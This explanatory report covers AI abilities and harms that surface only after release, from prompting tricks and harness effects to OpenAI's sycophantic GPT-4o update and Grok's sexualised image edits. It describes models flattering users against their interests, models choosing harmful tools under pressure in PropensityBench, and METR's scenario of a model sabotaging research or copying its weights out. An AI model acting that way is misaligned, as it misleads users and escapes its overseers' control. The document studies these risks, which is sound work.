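# Surprises after an AI model's release: hidden abilities and harms that arise from use

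## What are the two kinds of surprise?

Companies test AI language models before release, but people still find things afterwards that the tests did not show. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to questions raised the score of a model OpenAI already offered to customers from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic word problems. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it a few days later, as the company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

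In the arithmetic case, the model did not change. It could already solve most of the problems, but asking plainly did not bring that out. A latent capability is an ability that is present in a released model but that testing before release did not show. In the chatbot case, flattery does damage when somebody relies on it, so the harm depends on who is using the model, for what and for how long. This is a deployment-context harm. Other examples are emotional dependence on a chatbot and the reinforcement of a user's delusions. Either kind counts as a post-release surprise if the developer's assessment before release omitted it or badly misjudged it.

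The distinction matters in practice because a developer can search for hidden abilities with only the model, some computing time and a lot of ingenuity. No one can use that method to find out what a lonely person will do with the model over six months.

### How developers build a model and check it

A language model is a program that estimates how probable different pieces of text are, which lets it continue a text it receives. The text that a user or tester supplies is called the prompt, and its wording strongly affects the output. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing, after which it continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. They then train it further to behave like one.

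For ChatGPT, OpenAI describes that further round as two steps. The company first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, and OpenAI rates the responses with a set of "reward signals" and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. Nobody writes that behaviour down line by line, which is one reason developers have to test a finished model to find out how the rewards have made it behave.

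OpenAI's account of its review process in spring 2025 gives a fair idea of the usual stages. Staff test the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Experts talk to it and judge how it feels to use. Safety evaluations can block a launch. At the time, they dealt mostly with malicious users but also included high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. For its most capable models, the company checks whether the release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and it arranges red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model fail. A small number of users then receive the new version in an A/B test, which compares it with the current version. The company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer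 and how they use the model. For big launches, it also publishes a system card, which describes the safety testing.

Nearly all of this examines what the model writes. The exception is the A/B test, which observes real users, but through aggregate signals, and a thumbs-up is a poor guide to whether a conversation did someone good. The following sections use "model-level pre-release assessment" to mean tests and risk judgements that rest on a model's outputs, without observation of its users.

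### Capability, propensity and deployment context

A capability is something a model can do with some prompt, set of tools or other method of use, whether or not anyone has found that method. Testers can therefore confirm a capability by finding one method that works, but they cannot rule it out because one method failed. The search for methods that work, such as better prompts, added tools, repeated sampling or light extra training, is called elicitation.

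A propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way in a given kind of situation. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The deployment context is who uses the model, for what, for how long, through which product and in what circumstances.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what it thinks of their plan to leave a steady job and sell home-made chilli sauce. The model may well have the capability to work out that the sauce costs more to make than it will sell for. Its propensity is how often it points this out to a person who is plainly excited, instead of praising the idea. The harm that praise does depends on the deployment context. A student doing a classroom exercise loses a few marks, but the same words from the same model can do serious harm to a parent who is about to spend the family's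 savings and has come back every night for a month to hear the plan praised again.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give a workplace version: a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks, and capable of the best allocation, but that shows a bias of gender or age when it hands out responsibilities. They also put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematics. A standard formula from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

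$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $A$ is a scaling factor, so that success is likely only when the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their example is a system with a liking for red that must choose the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, a slight preference for red spoils the choice. If the blue pot holds 200, the system can prefer red quite strongly and still choose correctly.

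The acceptable limits therefore depend on the task, not the model. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues name sycophancy as a propensity but did not measure it (their experiments covered colour preference, risk aversion, extraversion and the willingness to make claims about things one does not know). Still, the idea of an acceptable range applies fairly easily to a chatbot's warmth. Encouragement that suits a nervous student may be far too much for someone in a manic episode, and a developer that ships one default personality ships it to both. OpenAI acknowledged much the same problem in its first post on the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that no single default could suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, across every culture and context.

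### Three meanings of "surprise"

People use the word "surprise" for three different failures. Sometimes nobody had identified the hazard. Sometimes the developer had identified it but misjudged how often it would occur. And sometimes people inside the company knew about the hazard and the company released the model anyway.

A misjudged frequency is easy to underrate because the developer can truthfully say that it knew of the problem. Suppose it expects a harmful pattern of use in one user out of 100,000 and the true figure is one in 1,000. With 500 million weekly users, the pattern would affect 500,000 people instead of 5,000. These figures are invented, but they show why prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs, will be important in the sections on dependence and delusion.

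Risk analysts have a similar scheme. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to one's knowledge or beliefs. It divides such events into unknown unknowns, "unknown knowns" (known to others but not to the analyst), and events the analyst judged to have negligible probability. Unknown knowns are a useful addition because a developer's list can omit a hazard that psychiatrists, or the moderators of a users' forum, could have named at once. Aven separates the types because each calls for different measures, and the same holds here. Wider consultation helps with hazards that outsiders already know about, and better measurement helps with misjudged frequencies.

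Neither helps much when the company has heard a warning and set it aside. Aven's scheme does not cover this case because it is not a gap in knowledge. The GPT-4o update was at least partly such a case. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some of the expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company launched the update because its other results were good. Most users were surprised, but some of those testers may have been less surprised.

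### What is missing from the list

In a probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant, an analyst lists the events that could start an accident, traces how each could develop as equipment fails or operators make mistakes, and estimates how often each sequence would occur. Anything left off the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" in its guidance for the uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk that the analysis does not account for.

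The guidance divides these into contributors that the analyst knows about but has left out, and contributors that are unknown. A known omission might be a missing earthquake analysis or a choice not to model accidents during shutdown. The analyst can extend the model to cover it, or do a bounding calculation to show that it adds little even under pessimistic assumptions. Neither is possible for an unknown contributor, so the NRC relies on other methods, such as safety margins. The guidance also mentions effects that assessments typically omit because no one agrees on how to model them, such as ageing equipment and organisational factors. Emotional dependence on a chatbot looks a lot like this last kind of omission, because a developer can know that it happens and still have no accepted way to quantify it before release.

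It is less clear what a safety margin would be for a chatbot. The nearest equivalent is probably the ability to withdraw an update quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully reverse an update in April 2025, but withdrawing an update protects people only after somebody has noticed the problem.

### Where each kind of surprise shows up

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three layers at which a developer can evaluate a system, each taking in more context than the last. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers the people who use the system and what happens to them. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment.

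Their worked example is misinformation. Evaluators can tell from outputs alone whether a system tends to produce false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on the reader, the setting, and whether the product labels its content as synthetic, so evaluators have to study users. Any harm to public trust in the media depends on still other things, such as whether there are institutions that check facts. The boundaries between the layers are gradual, and evaluators can work on all the layers at once.

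A latent capability belongs to the capability layer because the model has it whether or not anyone uses it, though any damage still requires a person who uses it for a purpose. Emotional dependence and reinforced delusions belong to the human interaction layer. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects in this layer may appear only over time, so researchers have to follow the same people for a while. They add that an effect can be too small to detect in individual users but noticeable across a whole society, so part of the problem belongs to the systemic layer.

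Researchers have studied these layers very unevenly. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most looked at model outputs in isolation. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite that review's findings that less than 6% of evaluations accounted for interaction between people and AI and less than 10% considered broader contextual factors. The count predates the GPT-4o update by more than a year, so it doesn't show current practice, but it does describe the field's habits before that episode. Rauh and colleagues also point out that without context, evaluators can measure only what they have already anticipated. In the nuclear engineers' terms, a larger benchmark improves the estimates for items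 on the list but does little to make the list more complete.

Propensity fits badly into this division. Weidinger and colleagues place the rate of false statements and harmful stereotypes in the capability layer, although both are propensities as this report uses the term. Their placement makes some sense because a tester can count both without observing any users, but the count depends on the situation. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to measure what a model would do rather than what it can do. Each of its 5,874 simulated tasks offered a model a safe tool and a harmful tool that would both finish the job, with an explicit warning about the consequences of the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool returned error messages, and the researchers added pressures such as a deadline or scarce resources. Models that mostly behaved well without pressure chose the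 harmful tool far more often under it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on the measure of harmful choices. When the researchers gave the harmful tool an innocent-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

These were artificial tasks about things like computer intrusion, very different from conversations about a user's marriage. But they show that a model has no single rate of bad behaviour that a tester could measure once and print in a system card. The rate varies with the kind of situation, and which situations are common depends on the users. A mismatch between the inputs in testing and the inputs in use is called distribution shift, and it can develop without the developer noticing as people's habits change. After the April update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal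 advice, which it had not seen as much even a year before.

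## How do abilities come to light only after release?

Before a release, testers choose how to word each question, how many answers to collect, and which tools and software to connect to the model. Users make different choices, and there are many more of them, so some find abilities the testers missed.

### Predictable training, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that developers can forecast a large model's overall training performance quite accurately, but not its specific abilities. Developers measure overall performance by the loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. As they increase computing power, data and model size together, the loss falls along a smooth curve that they can extend to a model nobody has built yet. A company can use this forecast to help justify the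 cost of a large training run without knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

Ganguli and colleagues give three-digit addition as one example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Any one task contributes only a tiny part of the loss, so performance on it can change a lot while the total loss changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day.

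Part of the jump may come from the marking, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of three digits right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^3$. As $q$ rises from 20% to 43% to 93%, the score goes from 0.8% to 8% to 80%, so the model's skill may have grown more evenly than the scores did. But a developer would need to test addition and mark each digit separately to notice this steadier growth.

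Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a finished model accepts any text, so its makers may not know about an ability until someone enters an input that elicits it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, fine-tuned GPT-3 solely for the game, but players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

### New prompts and repeated attempts

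A small change to the input can be enough to reveal an ability, as Kojima and colleagues showed in 2022 with their step-by-step prompt. They tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They first added "Let's think step by step" to the end of each question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. In a second prompt, they gave the model the question and its reasoning and asked for the final answer. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, so the model can use a written intermediate result in the next step of a calculation. Scores rose on easy arithmetic problems and also on GSM8K, a harder set of word problems, where the model went from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, went from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

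The step-by-step prompt did not always help. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the low starting scores also came from the wording of the ordinary prompt. On StrategyQA, another commonsense test, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% when the ordinary prompt used one wording and 54.3% when it used "The answer is". The step-by-step prompt scored 54.8%, only half a point higher. A tester who had used only the first wording would have badly underestimated the model.

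These results are now dated. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes models that the company trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. A developer testing such a model would be unlikely to overlook step-by-step reasoning, but it could still overlook other techniques that users come up with later.

Repeated sampling can reveal abilities even when the prompt stays the same. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A method called self-consistency collects several lines of reasoning and takes the most common final answer. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 70.1%.

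Some abilities need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, a tester who makes five attempts has a 4.9% chance of seeing the ability, while someone who makes 500 has a 99.3% chance. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model may keep making the same mistake. Somebody also has to recognise the success among the failures, which is easy when the output is a program that either runs or crashes but much harder when it is an argument that sounds plausible.

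Land (2026), an independent researcher, worked on this problem of recognition in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Land's software generates up to 29 candidate solutions for each puzzle by having models reason in text, study the puzzle as an image, or write code. It then runs a judge model three times on all the reasoning together to choose two answers, the number the benchmark allows. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time, scored 54.2%.

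Land argues that on puzzles existing systems can't solve, often only a few attempts reach the right answer, so a majority vote discards it. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, but ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, verified the main score on puzzles it does not publish. The software combined GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3, so the whole improvement can't be credited to either model alone. Many others also built software around other companies' models. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report, describes repeated refinement of solutions, including software built on commercial systems, as the year's defining theme.

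### Tools, surrounding software and light training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit for measuring how much a model gains from tools, prompts, software that organises its work, methods for choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. If a model was trained with computing power $C$ and a later method raises its score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the estimated computing power that training would have needed to reach the same score without the method.

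Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5.

These methods were also cheap to apply. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and in some cases less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing power that trained GPT-4, of which those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, though they also need the model's weights (its trained parameters) or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Some methods instead make the model more expensive to use.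 Generating 100 candidate solutions and having a second model rate them made each answer about 200 times as expensive.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues based them only on results from other people's papers, and say they don't have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also often narrow. A calculator improves a model's arithmetic but not its legal advice, whereas 20 times as much training would probably improve both.

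A recent example involves the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

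Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so the higher score didn't come from spending more on the test.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which tests models from different companies under the same conditions. But someone who wants to know how much the model can do, perhaps because the ability is dangerous, needs the higher score, since users can choose the better software. The difference between the two figures does not measure progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made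 the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

Two months before, OpenAI had run a similar experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out each game afresh at every turn and gradually lost access to its earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline and is not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support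 the same conclusion.

Light training is harder to interpret because it changes the weights. It may bring out an ability the model nearly had already, or teach it a new one. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions, is probably closer to the first case. Davidson and colleagues put its gain in instruction-following at more than 3,900, for extra training worth about 0.31% of the original, but they found no gain on many standard language tests. With so little extra training, the model probably learned to use what it already knew when given an instruction, rather than learning much more about the world.

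### Many people trying

Sometimes an ability goes unnoticed only because no one has thought to ask for it. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, typed an open problem into ChatGPT and got back a proof. The problem, one of many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had conjectured an upper limit on a certain score for such sets when all their numbers are very large, and specialists had failed to prove it. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Price used a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro and did not know the problem's history.

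Price used no clever technique that a tester could have missed. He and a collaborator, Kevin Barreto, had been trying Erdős problems on ChatGPT since late 2025, at first choosing them at random. Nobody reports how many attempts failed, so we can't estimate the model's success rate from this case. Experts were also needed to make use of the result. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician who had worked on the problem himself, called the raw proof quite poor, and he and Terence Tao rewrote it to bring out the main idea. Tao thinks earlier researchers had all taken the same slightly wrong first step, and that the problem may have been easier than they expected.

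OpenAI's model o3 had an ability with more worrying uses. OpenAI announced the model on 16 April 2025, and two days later PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reported that users had discovered it could work out where a photograph was taken. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) recommended trying this with a picture that has no obvious landmarks. He had to turn off ChatGPT's memory first, because otherwise the model used clues from his earlier conversations.

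Willison also described a more careful trial by Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess a location from images. Over five rounds, o3 narrowly beat him on total score. Its guess was better in only two rounds, but those two guesses were close enough to the true locations to give it the win. Patterson then put false GPS coordinates into the image files, and o3 flagged the mismatch between the coordinates, which were in suburban Bangkok, and the Andean scene in the picture.

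Five rounds against one player is a small trial, but researchers soon tested the skill more systematically. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 14 models on real photographs. It attributes the privacy risk to the models' ability to reason from visual clues, combined with the lack of any mechanism to stop them using private ones. Removing the location data from a file does not solve the problem. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary images and found that models could still locate many scenes from what was visible. General features of a scene mostly helped them find the rough area, and small, distinctive details helped them find the exact place.

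OpenAI evidently knew something about ChatGPT's ability to guess where a photo was taken before users made a craze of it. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze to an example in the company's own launch announcement. Users then showed how well the skill worked on ordinary pictures and how easily a stranger could misuse it.

### Was the ability there at release?

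Researchers can apply the later method to the weights exactly as the company first released them and see whether the ability appears. If it does, the model had the ability at release. If the ability appears only with newer weights, the developer added it later. An ability present at release was latent only if the developer's own test records did not already show it, even if it surprised the public.

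GPT-5.6 Sol is an unusually clear case of an ability that was present at release, because OpenAI changed only two settings, not the model. But ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, already used both settings, so the surprise was more about the benchmark than the products. The ability was also clearly present in o3, since an ordinary prompt was enough to bring it out from the first week. Only OpenAI's test records could show how well the company understood that skill.

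When a method brings in other models or extra training, the rerun needs a control. One could apply the same method to a much weaker model. If that model does just as well, the method probably supplied most of the ability. With Land's software, one could also remove GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 and see how far the score falls.

Outsiders often can't do any of this. They can rerun a model if its weights are public or the company still offers it unchanged. Only the developer can test a withdrawn model with private weights, such as o3, which OpenAI now lists as no longer in production.

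### A known ability in a new product

The sexualised images that people made with Grok around January 2026 also shocked the public, but for a different reason. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is part of the social network X. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that a new editing feature let users alter pictures of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini". More and more people did so from late December. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a 24-hour analysis by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI). She counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour.

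The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over 3 million of women, men and children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used an AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images, found that 65% were sexualised, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and images that users generated from text alone.

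xAI could apply the rerun test by giving a photograph and the same request to the image model as it was before the new feature, but neither result would make this a latent capability. If the old model complied, the feature only made an existing ability easier to reach. If it refused or failed, xAI added a new ability, but did so openly, since the feature was meant for altering photographs.

Other evidence suggests that the ability was familiar. TechSpot notes that xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for explicit content the previous August. Websites for undressing people in photographs already existed, though the New York Times found that Grok's output in a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other sites. The setting was new, because anyone on a large social network could now make such a picture by replying to somebody's post, and Grok would publish the result there.

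The remedies also addressed how people used the product. According to Engadget, xAI limited editing of existing images to paying users on 9 January, and five days later X restricted edits that undressed real people. The harm depended on who could use the feature, whose pictures they could edit, and who would see the results. It was therefore a deployment-context harm, even though it also required a model capable of producing the images.

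### Surprises before release

Developers and outside testers now find some surprising abilities before customers do. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 and reported that it had helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people to learn an unfamiliar game, even when they won. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. When testers let it run code, it wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrols' movements.

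These abilities are harmless in a puzzle game, but a dangerous one could appear in the same way inside a company without the public knowing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that safety policies had focused too much on release. It accepts that such testing can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime. But thieves can steal a model that a company has never released, and employees can misuse it in secret. A model that acts on its own may also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company.

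The rerun test gives METR's argument some support. If an ability was present in the released weights, it was also present when the company held the only copies. A thief or an employee who knew the right method could have used the ability before any customer had access. The argument applies much less to emotional dependence, which develops only when people talk to the chatbot for weeks or months.

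METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights, monitor what staff and models do, and disclose more about unreleased models. Testing earlier could still miss abilities, because it would depend on the methods available at the time. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", meaning that a company would adopt protective measures while a model's measured ability was still below the dangerous level. The right size for the buffer is hard to determine, because they could not tell how much several improvements would add when combined, or whether the gains would grow or shrink in larger models.

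## Why did OpenAI's review miss the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o had gone through several stages of review, but within days its flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, without any clever prompting.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to every conversation. This was a quick way to limit the damage because it required no retraining. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it proactively, and its release notes gave too little detail about what had changed.

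### How training made the model more sycophantic

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them in one model and then evaluated that model for launch. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

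One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is often useful, because it usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and they can rate advice before they act on it. Reinforcement learning on these ratings then makes agreeable answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

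Some invented numbers show how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the model can give the person with the chilli-sauce plan a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal $P$ gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal $T$ gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)P + wT.$$

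With $w = 0.3$, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.66. Suppose a different change raises the primary signal's score for the flattering answer from 0.6 to 0.7. Without the thumbs signal, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.73 to 0.71, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights or any results from models trained with one of the changes left out. The explanation is therefore the company's own judgement, which outsiders can't check without the withdrawn model.

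The role of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, is even less certain. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the effects of sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. One plausible reason is that memory gives the model more of a person's opinions and hopes to agree with. If so, a test that starts every conversation from scratch would miss the effect. In its first post on the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

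### What each stage of the review measured

The update generally did well on benchmarks, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. This was a serious gap, because a model can become much more sycophantic without scoring worse on ordinary tests.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, showed this with GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model. They used system prompts to create an "objective" version that put accuracy first, a gently supportive one, and a strongly sycophantic one that agreed with users even at the expense of the facts. A baseline version had no such instructions. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, all four scored between 53% and 55%. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers and argued for different ones. The objective version finished with 81.9% of answers correct, the baseline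 with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the four were equally reliable.

The expert testers who felt that something was off came closest to finding the problem. But some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during testing. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave.

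The safety evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects, so they were unlikely to catch everyday flattery. Someone who wants praise for a bad business plan isn't malicious and may never mention suicide or illness. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects the user's attitude back, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process. It had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

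The small number of users who tried the update in the A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so the part of the test that relied on them had the same weakness as the training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups. More participants would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this error.

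OpenAI then chose the good figures over the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to let the automated evaluations and the A/B test overrule the testers. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt might release very little. In this case, a sycophancy test could have given OpenAI a measurement as well as an impression. OpenAI promised to add such tests, to block launches over behavioural problems even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

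### Can user approval detect sycophancy?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on how people respond to sycophantic models. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. According to their 2025 preprint, the GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024. The April update therefore probably worsened a tendency that ChatGPT already had, and restoring the previous version would not have removed it.

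The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a sycophantic version, told to treat their actions as justified, or a version told to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

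In the other two experiments, people read a single reply about an imagined conflict, and the effect on how right they felt was larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points. Telling them that an AI rather than a person had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not significantly change its effect on their judgement.

Neither chatbot in the live experiment was neutral, so the results show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These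 people were more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they chose had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

Another of their experiments lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was small, at 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), and people with the sycophantic chatbot did not spend less time with others. Even so, ratings collected after each conversation would have shown only that users liked the sycophantic chatbot better.

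Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,099 people, in which a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic.

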